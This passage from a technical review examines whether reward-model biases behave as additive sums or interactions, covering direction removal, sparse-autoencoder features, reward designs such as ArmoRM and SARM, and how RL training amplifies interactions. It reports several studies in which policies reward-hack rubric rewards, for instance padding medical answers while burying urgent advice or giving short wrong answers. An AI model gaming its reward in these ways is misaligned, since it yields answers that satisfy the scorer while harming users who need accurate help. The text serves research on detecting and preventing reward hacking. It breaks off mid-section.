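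The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. The five reward models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before any correction, and correcting for hedging did not change that average. Correcting for length lowered it to 69.3%, as did correcting for length, hedging and an answer's position in a list together.

Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing it. Nadaf added varying amounts of six concept directions to the Skywork model's internal state, and the score changed almost linearly with the amount added. Each unit of the direction for agreement with the user raised the score by about one point. This doesn't show that the model treats agreement additively, because r = w·h + b produces a straight line whenever the added vector reaches the last layer more or less unchanged. That seems to have happened here, because each of the six slopes is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the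 cosine of the angle between that concept's direction and w.

The labels on the directions may also be unreliable. Adding the confidence direction raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and adding the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. If confidence and hedging are opposites, at least one of these directions must contain something else that raises the score.

### Biases that yield and biases that resist

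Fein and colleagues divide reward model biases into two classes. Removing a direction mostly corrects the first class, which covers biases about length, hedging and position. It is less effective on the second, which covers agreement with the user and "model style", a tendency to give higher or lower scores to text that is typical of a particular language model.

To support this division, they ran a check that doesn't involve the scores. They trained a linear classifier to tell two kinds of response apart from h, removed the direction it had used, and trained another classifier on what was left. If a single direction carries the distinction, the first classifier should have an AUC near 1 and the next one should be close to guessing, at 0.5. The table gives the range over the five reward models:

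| What the classifier separates | Class | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise responses | Yields | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | Yields | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions in a list | Yields | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model styles | Resists | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with right and with wrong guesses | Resists | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

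The hedging results fit the division well, but the results for position and model style are hard to tell apart. Both start in the same range, and removing a single direction reduces both nearly to chance, so the check gives little reason to classify them differently.

The row for agreement reports a different kind of test from the one for hedging. The hedging classifier separated hedged responses from unhedged ones. In the agreement test, every response agreed with the user, and the classifier had to separate agreement with right guesses from agreement with wrong ones. The equivalent hedging test would separate hedged correct answers from hedged wrong ones. The low AUC for agreement therefore doesn't show that agreement lacks a direction of its own. Fein and colleagues take it to mean that agreement with right guesses and agreement with wrong guesses share a direction.

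A bonus can therefore resist linear correction without any interaction, and for agreement the evidence favors an additive bonus. The score is a linear function of h, so if the best linear classifier on h can barely separate agreement with right guesses from agreement with wrong ones, the score can't separate them much better across questions. The reward model then gives roughly the same bonus to both. As the previous section showed, such a bonus is hard to correct even if the score is a plain sum.

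Removing a direction can also fail to eliminate a bias when the score has no interactions but is a curved function of a feature. Take the earlier example of a score that depends only on length and rises half as fast after 200 words. Suppose h stores the count of words up to 200 in one number and the count beyond 200 in another. Responses of 100, 200 and 400 words then score 1, 2 and 3. If we take the direction between the shortest and longest responses and remove it from h, those two score the same, but the 200-word response scores 0.6 points more than either. The score still depends on length, though in a different way.

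A feature may also occupy several directions. In the smallest Skywork model, a classifier could still separate verbose from concise responses with an AUC of 0.77 after the removal. Removing more directions might eliminate the rest of the feature, but it could also remove something useful.

### Features that exist only in combination

A more direct way to find interactions is to look for activations inside the network that respond to combinations of response features. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that help with this by rewriting a layer's output as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list of tens of thousands. Each feature ideally stands for one recognizable property.

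Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about seven billion parameters and found a feature that responds to "No problem" only if "Thank you" comes before it. Like c × g, this feature is a single number that depends on two properties of the text. When the researchers added "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France, the score rose considerably. Switching off four features that respond to parts of this phrase removed much of the gain, and for some wordings all of it.

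The preference model presumably learned that "No problem" is a good reply to a user's thanks. The same feature also responds when a chatbot writes both the thanks and the reply, which chatbots in the training data probably never did. The model is fairly weak, and stronger ones may not make such a crude mistake. Measuring the interaction in points would also require the score of "No problem!" without any thanks, because "Thank you" alone produced part of the gain.

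The effect of a correction on combinations like this one depends on where in the network it acts. Sun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features that respond most consistently to Markdown, and most of the top hundred were in layers 1 to 3. They searched only layers 0 to 9 because their autoencoders reproduced later layers badly. Their view that later layers mix formatting with content is plausible, but this search couldn't test it.

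If a researcher suppresses a formatting feature in layer 2, later layers can't combine it with anything, so the correction removes its interactions as well as its main effect. Removing a direction just before the last layer leaves existing combinations in place, as in the table of four answers. The earlier correction is better unless the interaction is worth keeping.

### Watching the score change word by word

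An ordinary reward model produces a number at every token of a response, but training uses only the last one, the final score, so the earlier numbers are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained "temporally coherent" reward models in which the number at each token estimates the final score from the text so far. The training adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry objective. One is the squared difference between each token's number and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' numbers.

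With the largest network tested, comparing the reward model's scores halfway through two responses identified the better one 88.9% of the time, up from 60.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed (93.6% against 93.5%). The overall RewardBench 2 score rose from 73.4 to 74.4 for this network but fell from 72.2 to 71.1 for the next largest.

Nikulkov used one of these models to score answers to "What is the capital of Italy?". "Rome" alone scored highest. When the answer continued with "also known as The Eternal City", the running score fell, then partly recovered once the nickname turned out to be true. The score also fell when the same phrase ended with "The City of Love", and when the answer became "Rome, GA", a town in Georgia.

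The two nicknames are similar in length and style, so the model must be responding to whether the phrase is true of Rome. At the level of words, this is an interaction, because "The City of Love" is an error next to "Rome" but would suit an answer about Paris. At the level of broader features, the scores could still be additive, with one penalty for unnecessary words and another for a false statement.

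Another of Nikulkov's examples shows an interaction with the prompt. The user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response continues to an eleventh. The reward model lowers the score at the eleventh number, although that number would be appropriate if the user had asked for eleven.

The changes in the running score from token to token always add up to the final score but, like SHAP values, they don't test whether the model is additive. Each change depends on all the text before it and on how unexpected the token is. If the model can already predict a polite closing phrase, the phrase barely changes the running score when it arrives, however many points it is worth. In Nikulkov's tests, the running scores also only approximated the expected final score.

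### Designs that fix the form of the sum

Instead of investigating how an existing reward model combines features, developers can build one whose formula they know in advance. The main designs differ in what they add up and in where they leave room for interactions:

| Design | What it adds up | Weights | Where interactions can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional preference model (2023) | 13 marks from a language model | Same for all prompts | Inside a mark |
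| ArmoRM (2024) | 19 predicted ratings | Depend on the prompt | Inside a rating, or between a rating and the prompt |
| SARM (2026) | Sparse features | Same for all prompts | Inside a feature, or through the limit on active features |

The oldest and simplest design is the compositional preference model. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) asked a language model to mark each response separately on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and whether it was too long. They then fitted one weight per feature to predict people's choices, so a response's score is the weighted sum of its marks.

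They compared this design with an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5, a language model with three billion parameters. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each prompt, and another language model, Claude 2, compared the pick with a random response from the same 16. On a set of conversations with an assistant, the ordinary reward model's picks won 59% of the time. The compositional model's picks won 74% of the time with marks from Flan-T5 and 81% with marks from GPT-3.5. On a set of forum questions, the corresponding figures were 56%, 58% and 67%, and the difference between 56% and 58% is within the margin of error.

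The compositional models were also more robust. Go and colleagues used an established reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, trained models of both designs to imitate it, and used them to select responses from increasingly large batches. With both designs, the trained models' scores for the selected responses rose faster than the established model's scores, but the gap was smaller for the compositional models.

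These results are from 2023 and involve language models that are now obsolete. They also don't isolate the effect of additivity, because the two designs differ in their features as well as in their formula. A fairer test would use the same 13 marks in a formula that allows interactions.

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* uses only 13 parameters to combine feature scores, but the scores themselves come from a language model with billions of parameters. A summary of the paper says "It is really hard to reward-hack with only 13 parameters at hand!", but a policy can still learn to write text that the language model scores as factual even when it isn't. An interaction can also occur within a single feature score, since the language model may score the same hedge differently in a right answer and a wrong one.

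ArmoRM combines ratings of a response using weights that depend on the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a layer on top of an existing reward model to predict 19 kinds of rating, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, small network, called the gate, takes only the prompt as input and assigns each rating a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The gate can therefore give safety a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when the prompt is a mathematics problem.

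Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtracted some of the verbosity rating from each:

r = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity)

Each λᵢ is set so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. Multiplying out the formula gives a total verbosity penalty of Σ gᵢ(prompt) × λᵢ, which also changes with the prompt. For a given prompt, the score is exactly additive in the 19 ratings. Across prompts, it contains interactions between the ratings and the prompt. But the gate doesn't take the response as input, so it can't give hedging a different weight when the answer is wrong.

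ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench in 2024, up from 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, and fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues changed the training data and the design together, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

SARM replaces the hand-written list with features from a sparse autoencoder (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*). It consists of the first half of a language model's layers, followed by a sparse autoencoder and one trained weight per feature. The score is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight. The autoencoder has 16 features for each dimension of its input vector, and a language model labels each feature from texts that activate it.

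The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the gain did not come from the formula's structure alone. Smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, but without an ordinary reward model of the same size for comparison, we can't say whether the design made them less accurate. Newer reward models with an ordinary last layer have scored much higher. Fein and colleagues measured 89.4% for Skywork-Llama-8B on the same benchmark, though they may have averaged its parts differently.

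Knowing the formula makes some corrections easy. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, which raised the scores of good responses to unsafe requests and left other scores almost unchanged. The formula implies this result if the feature is inactive in the other responses.

But the labels can be misleading. The feature labelled as ethical considerations also responds to a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. A developer who increased the feature's weight to encourage ethical answers might also reward that closing line.

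SARM's sum is not fully additive because the model keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each response and sets the rest to zero. Adding a sentence that activates a new feature can therefore remove another feature's contribution, even if the text behind that other feature hasn't changed.

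## How training exploits interactions and how it exploits sums

The effect of a sum or an interaction on a policy depends on what training maximizes. This is usually the policy's average score minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is the same model before this training. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of responses have moved. Lamparth and colleagues state the policy that maximizes this objective, a result they trace back to 2007:

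π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x before training, π*(y|x) is the probability at the optimum, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, training multiplies a response's odds against a rival by exp(2) ≈ 7.4 if the response scores one point higher. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the size of a bonus matters only relative to β.

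If a score depends only on one yes-or-no feature worth m points, training multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(m/β). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a case of this kind, in which the feature is agreement with the user, and concludes that optimization can amplify a gap in average score between agreeing and correcting responses but cannot create one. The gap has to come from the comparisons the reward model learned from.

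### Two features at once

Now take two yes-or-no features, a and b, coded as 1 or 0. The score for a given prompt is

r = m₁a + m₂b + γab

where γ is the interaction. To measure how strongly the features go together, we can use the odds ratio:

OR = P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only a) × P(only b))

It is 1 if the features are independent and above 1 if they tend to occur together. To get its value after training, we multiply each of the four probabilities by exp(r/β) for that kind of response. The rescaling constant appears twice above the line and twice below it, so it cancels, and so do the main terms:

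OR after = OR before × exp((r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀)/β) = OR before × exp(γ/β)

If the score is a sum, γ is zero and the odds ratio doesn't change, however large m₁ and m₂ are. An interaction raises the log odds ratio by γ/β.

Suppose each feature occurs in 20% of responses before training, independently of the other. Each adds 0.5 points, and β is 0.5.

| Response has | Share before training | Score if a sum | Share after training | Score with γ = 1 | Share after training |
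|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 64% | 0 | 35% | 0 | 17% |
| Only a | 16% | 0.5 | 24% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Only b | 16% | 0.5 | 24% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Both | 4% | 1 | 16% | 2 | 59% |

With the sum, the frequency of each feature rises to 40% of responses. The two features are still independent, so they occur together in 40% of 40%, or 16%, of responses. With the interaction, the frequency of each feature rises to 71%, they occur together in 59% of responses, and the odds ratio is 7.4.

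The interaction also makes each feature's average effect on the score smaller before training than after. Adding a to a response raises the score by 0.5 + γ × P(b) on average, because the response gets the extra point only if b is present. This average is 0.7 points before training, when 20% of responses contain b, and about 1.2 points afterwards, when 71% do. An auditor who measured 0.7 for each feature and assumed a sum would predict that 25% of responses contain both features after training. An auditor who added one feature at a time to responses with neither would measure 0.5 and predict 16%.

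Developers test a reward model on one set of responses, but the trained policy produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues call this general problem a gap between measurement and optimization.

The weaker the penalty, the more the interaction matters:

| β | Both features, if a sum | Both features, with γ = 1 | Average effect of one feature after training, with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 20% | 0.9 |
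| 0.5 | 16% | 59% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 98% | 1.5 |

Training amplifies useful interactions in the same way. With the two-point interaction in the original table of four answers, training would add 2/β to the log odds ratio between being wrong and being hedged, so the policy's hedges would become a better sign that it is wrong. An additive score could make hedging more or less common, but it would not change that log odds ratio.

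### What real training may change

These results are a derivation, and real training may depart from each of its assumptions.

The score of a real response depends on more than two features. If responses with both features also tend to be better written, we have to replace exp(r/β) for each kind of response with its average over all responses of that kind. The odds ratio can then change even if the score is additive. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) has an example of how much other features can matter. When a language model wrote matched pairs of responses with and without the keyword "AI", four public reward models gave the responses with the keyword lower average scores. But the responses with the keyword had higher average scores when the same reward models picked the best of several responses from a policy. Presumably those responses differed in other ways that the reward models scored highly.

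Training may also stop far from the optimum, because the policy learns only from responses it produces. In the example, 4% of responses start with both features. If the algorithm samples eight responses per prompt, the combination appears at least once for 28% of prompts. A combination that starts in 0.1% of responses appears for fewer than 1% of prompts, so a large bonus for it could have little effect on training for a long time. Once the combination appears, its spread can accelerate, because each feature becomes more valuable as the other becomes more common.

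Some developers set β to zero. The optimum is then whatever scores highest, and in the example both the sum and the interaction would lead to a policy that always uses both features. The interaction would only change how quickly training reached that policy.

The result holds for each prompt separately. If both features become common in answers about recipes but stay rare in answers to legal questions, they will be correlated across the pooled responses even if the score is a sum.

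### How a sum allows compensation

Training can also exploit a sum, because a response can make up for a failure on one feature with gains on others. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a medical question state the urgent advice clearly, and the other half bury it under extra tips. Clear advice adds one point to the score, and the tips add two in total. With β = 0.5, training raises the share of answers that bury the advice from 50% to 88%, even though clear advice always adds a point.

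This can happen only because the two features compete. If clear advice and extra tips were independent before training, optimizing a sum that gave points for both would make both more common.

Even when features don't compete, training on a sum mostly yields the features that were already easy for the policy to produce. Suppose two features are each worth one point, and the policy produces one in 40% of responses and the other in 1%. With β = 0.5, training raises the easy one to 83% and the hard one to 7%.

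The best evidence on compensation comes from rubric rewards. A rubric is a prompt-specific checklist of criteria such as "advises the user to call an ambulance". A language-model judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Rubric rewards therefore show what happens when a policy trains on a score known to be a sum, but not whether reward models are additive.

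*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used such a sum as the reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The study then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, the kind that training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians had agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

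Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two language-model judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

The incentive was visible before any training. The study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward, in points out of 100. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about a point, so the deletion and the added test had no clear effect. A policy could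 therefore drop the most important recommendation, name one more item and still gain several points.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with a different model and a more accurate judge. Responses to medical questions grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Judge models that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same model families that didn't use it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

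Mahmoud and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the rubrics left out important failures. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while the absence criteria showed no such link. These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out, and their experiment didn't vary the formula for combining the criteria, so it can't separate the effect of adding up the criteria from the effect of having the wrong ones.

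### Is the sum really the cause?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates the two by keeping the wording of every criterion and changing only how the verdicts turn into a reward. One version sorts the criteria into a few groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go, and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. In another, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single overall score.

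| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the responses by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The training prompts and rubric data don't explain it by themselves either, because a model that imitated example responses from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3, higher than the untrained model.

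This is good evidence that summing the criteria caused part of the damage, but most of the loss is unexplained. Even the best version stayed 17 points below the untrained model, and the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues blame could explain much of that gap. The effect also varied by subject. On a slightly different set of test prompts, training on a sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

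The main runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and adding one didn't solve the problem either. Setting its weight, β, to 0.04 restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model on both measures, so it gained little coverage. Judging by the formula for the optimum, this is because a larger β shrinks the effect of every point in the score, whichever criterion it comes from.

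The same problem appears outside medicine. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a tool-using agent, describes a reward with five terms, only one of which was for correctness. The agent could earn points on the other terms, such as citing its sources and avoiding redundant steps, more easily than it could find the right answer. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, also report that fixed weights steer training towards whichever components are easiest to improve or most often give a signal. Their method raises the weights of lagging components during training, but the reward at any given moment is still a sum.

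In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), the policy earned one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Both goals are reasonable, but nearly all responses became short while accuracy collapsed. When asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, for example, the policy gave a wrong answer in eight tokens. The collapse occurred under several ways of combining the rewards, and the paper attributes it to rules that give neither reward priority. Replacing the sum with another formula may therefore not be enough if the new formula also gives neither correctness nor brevity priority.

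Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. Criteria varied widely in the gap between the average scores of responses that met them and responses that didn't, and a criterion with a large gap counts for more in the sum. Rescaling the scores to equalize the gaps made the rankings worse. For one judge, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also stretches the noise around it. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better.

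### Interactions added on purpose

One way to stop compensation is a veto, a criterion that cancels the rest of the reward if the response fails it. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric score by a 1 or a 0 for each of several criteria meant to catch reward hacking, so a single violation makes the whole reward zero. A rubric criterion worth w points then adds w if the response passes the veto and nothing if it fails, so the interaction between the criterion and the veto is w points.

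Suppose a response earns W points only if it meets both of two criteria (a conjunction). The four possible scores are 0, 0, 0 and W, so neither criterion earns anything alone and the interaction is W. By the earlier derivation, training on this score raises the log odds ratio between the two criteria by W/β. This is the same mechanism that could make two biases spread together, but here it acts on two good properties.

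*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that when a group of criteria is rewarded only if all of them are met, the reward for meeting one of them more often is proportional to the probability that the others are met. This assumes the policy meets each criterion independently. In a group of three, the reward is 9% of the group's weight if the policy meets each of the other two 30% of the time, and 81% if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Naming one more item in an otherwise poor answer therefore adds very little reward. In the editing test, grouping the criteria changed the gain from naming an item from +7.3 points to −0.3.

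A conjunction covers only what its criteria mention. No criterion forbade an unnecessary test, so the final version of the method added a failure clause to each group. This clause names something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. With the rewritten groups, an unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares a sum with a product more directly. One component of its reward checks whether the policy's output passes an automatic test, and the other, a discriminator, checks whether the output resembles human work. On a coding puzzle where the policy can easily learn to cheat the test, the product removed the reward as soon as the discriminator detected the cheating, while the sum still gave cheating solutions points. Performance differed greatly between the two. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference. The value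 of an interaction evidently depends on whether the policy can easily earn one component without the other.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) add interactions only where one criterion depends on another. Some criteria have prerequisites. For instance, a response shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Other criteria apply only in certain circumstances. A penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer, for example, makes sense only if the response gives medical advice. A language model maps these dependencies, and their method, GEAR, uses the map to determine which scores to reduce.

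GEAR lowers a criterion's score gradually as its prerequisite's score falls. Suppose the judge gives "uses evidence" a score of 0.9 and its prerequisite, "facts are correct", 0.3. For a strong prerequisite, GEAR keeps a fifth of the credit when the prerequisite scores 0, so the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. A plain sum would count the full 0.9, while a hard rule that treats any prerequisite below 0.5 as failed would give no credit.

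### What vetoes and conjunctions cost

Hard rules did worse than the plain sum in Lv and colleagues' experiments. The table gives average scores over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law:

| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard rules | Gradual reduction (GEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Lv and colleagues suggest that hard rules discard deserved credit when the judge makes a mistake. Where human annotators confirmed that the prerequisite held, hard rules kept only 23% of the credit for the dependent criterion, compared with 65% for GEAR. Errors also accumulate when a response must meet every criterion in a group. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all ten criteria in a group will fail 40% of the time.

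The gain also depends on using the right interactions. On the medical benchmark, GEAR scored 62.9 with its map of dependencies and 55.8 with the same number of dependencies drawn at random, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. Two people checked 180 of the map's dependencies and judged 92% valid, but nobody measured how many real dependencies the map missed.

Strict conjunction can also weaken the learning signal. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of responses, so it learns nothing from a prompt if every response fails. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into a single group, every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled response groups. Appropriateness was as good as with several criteria groups, at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Giving each criteria group one of four levels of credit worked about as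 well as all-or-nothing verdicts. The benefit may therefore come from judging related criteria together, and the all-or-nothing rule may be unnecessary.

Judges don't always enforce a conjunction that a developer writes into a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that three stronger judges unanimously refused. The most common error, at 32.9%, was giving credit for one part of a criterion that required two. A policy can then earn the full reward by meeting only the easier part, which compensates for the missing one even though the conjunction was supposed to prevent this.

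Using several groups also has the drawback of encouraging longer responses, because the reward is still a sum across groups. Policies trained with the grouped reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote 9,800 characters per response, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Meeting isolated criteria no longer raised their reward much, but adding material that completed another group still did.

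### How quickly policies find a planted bonus

The experiments so far don't show when a policy will start to exploit a particular feature. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting biases in the reward. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the response against a rubric, and the reward rises by 0.5 if a second judge finds a planted feature. Each training run had one planted feature: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format.

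The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step when both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature had passed a threshold. They also computed the odds ratio between having the feature and succeeding at the task during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio with success | Exploitation begins at step |
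|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the less common a feature was in successful responses, the longer the policy took to exploit it, with no exceptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself discourages features that accompany failure and makes features that often accompany success more common, so the policy collects the bonus for those more often. The pattern held when they varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0.

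The policies that learned to praise themselves did so late in training, yet they did worst on separate tests. The one trained to follow instructions scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bonus, and the one trained on medical questions scored 36.1, compared with 47.4.

However, there are only six runs, and the two in which exploitation began latest both involve self-praise. Something else about self-praise, perhaps that it is rare at first, could therefore explain much of the pattern. Wang and colleagues give rarity as the likely reason the policy never exploited the bonus in the other two runs.

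The reward in this experiment adds the bonus to the rubric score, so the link between the feature and success comes from the policy's behavior. An additive reward can therefore lead to early or late exploitation, depending on which features the policy already tends to combine, even when the bonus doesn't interact with response quality.

### No experiment has isolated an interaction as the cause

No published experiment appears to isolate an interaction in a reward as the cause of reward hacking. CHERRL plants one bonus at a time, and Wang and colleagues leave combinations of biases to future work. In the experiments that compare sums with products or conjunctions, the added interactions reduced hacking or made little difference. The preference model that raised its score when "Thank you. No problem!" was added to a finished answer shows that a reward model can contain an exploitable interaction,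 but that test didn't train a policy on the score.

A modified version of CHERRL could test the derivation. In one run, a response would earn 0.5 points for each of two planted features and 1 more point for having both. In a control run, it would earn 0.7 points for each feature, with no bonus for having both. If each feature starts in 20% of responses, independently of the other, its average effect before training is the same under both rewards, so measuring average effects couldn't distinguish them. With β = 0.5, and if nothing else affected the score, the formula predicts that after training 59% of responses would contain both features in the first run, compared with 25% in the control.

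## What happens when one bias is corrected at a time

Developers usually correct a biased reward model by estimating how many points a feature contributes and subtracting them. For example, if the score seems to rise by one point per 100 words, they subtract one point per 100 words and train the policy on the adjusted score.

Correcting one bias at a time is safe under fairly strict conditions. Suppose the score r for a given prompt is f₁(length) + f₂(other features). Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), which here equals exp(f₁/β) × exp(f₂/β), and subtracting f₁ from the score removes the first factor. If length is independent of the other features in the reference policy's responses, the policy returns to its original length distribution, and training changes the other features exactly as it did before. The correction also assumes that extra length has no value of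 its own.

If features interact, correcting one bias at a time fails because no single f₁ is right for every response. Correlated features can make the correction fail even when f₁ is exactly right, because shorter responses also differ in the other features that usually vary with length.

### Estimating the term to subtract

Lamparth and colleagues define a score's linear reliance as the coefficients of the linear formula that comes closest to the score on an audit set. If Φ is the list of features and E is an average over the audit set, the coefficients are

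g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr]

The standard correction subtracts g₁ × length. If we refit the formula on the same audit set, the coefficient for length is zero and the others are unchanged.

The formula has to include the other features. Suppose the score is length plus confidence, both measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. A formula with length alone gives length a coefficient of 1.5, because the coefficient includes part of the effect of confidence. Subtracting 1.5 × length leaves a score of confidence minus half of length. This score is uncorrelated with length on the audit set, so the bias appears to be gone, but a longer response with the same confidence now scores lower.

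If the score is exactly linear in the features and the features vary separately, every audit set gives the same coefficients. With curves or interactions, the coefficients depend on which responses are used, as the average effect of hedging did in the first table of four answers. A developer whose audit set has 90% correct answers would measure an average hedging effect of −0.8 points and add 0.8 to every hedged answer. On hard questions, where 90% of answers are wrong, the average bonus for hedging would then rise from 0.8 to 1.6 points.

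Mixing prompts causes a similar error. Suppose length has no effect on the score within any given prompt, but prompts that call for long answers have higher baseline scores. A curve fitted to all the responses together will show the score rising with length. Subtracting that curve penalizes length within each prompt, where there was no bias before.

Lamparth and colleagues found evidence of this problem in Huang and colleagues' length correction, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. They had each of five reward models pick the best of 64 responses per prompt. Across all responses to general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a model picks from, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest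 Skywork model, this within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23. On school mathematics, the correction lowered the accuracy of the AllenAI model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Projection did better in the same test. Fein and colleagues find their direction by comparing long and short responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancel. On general instructions, projection brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models. The new picks won 51.5% to 54.4% of length-controlled comparisons with the old ones for four of the models, but only 46.2% for the AllenAI model.

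### Bias substitution with a perfect sum

Even a perfect estimate doesn't prevent harm when features are correlated. Suppose a score gives one point per standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, with no interactions, and only accuracy matters to users. In the reference policy's responses, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because hedges take up space, and 0.4 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. If the features follow a normal distribution and β is 1, the optimal policy's averages, in standard deviations above the reference policy, are:

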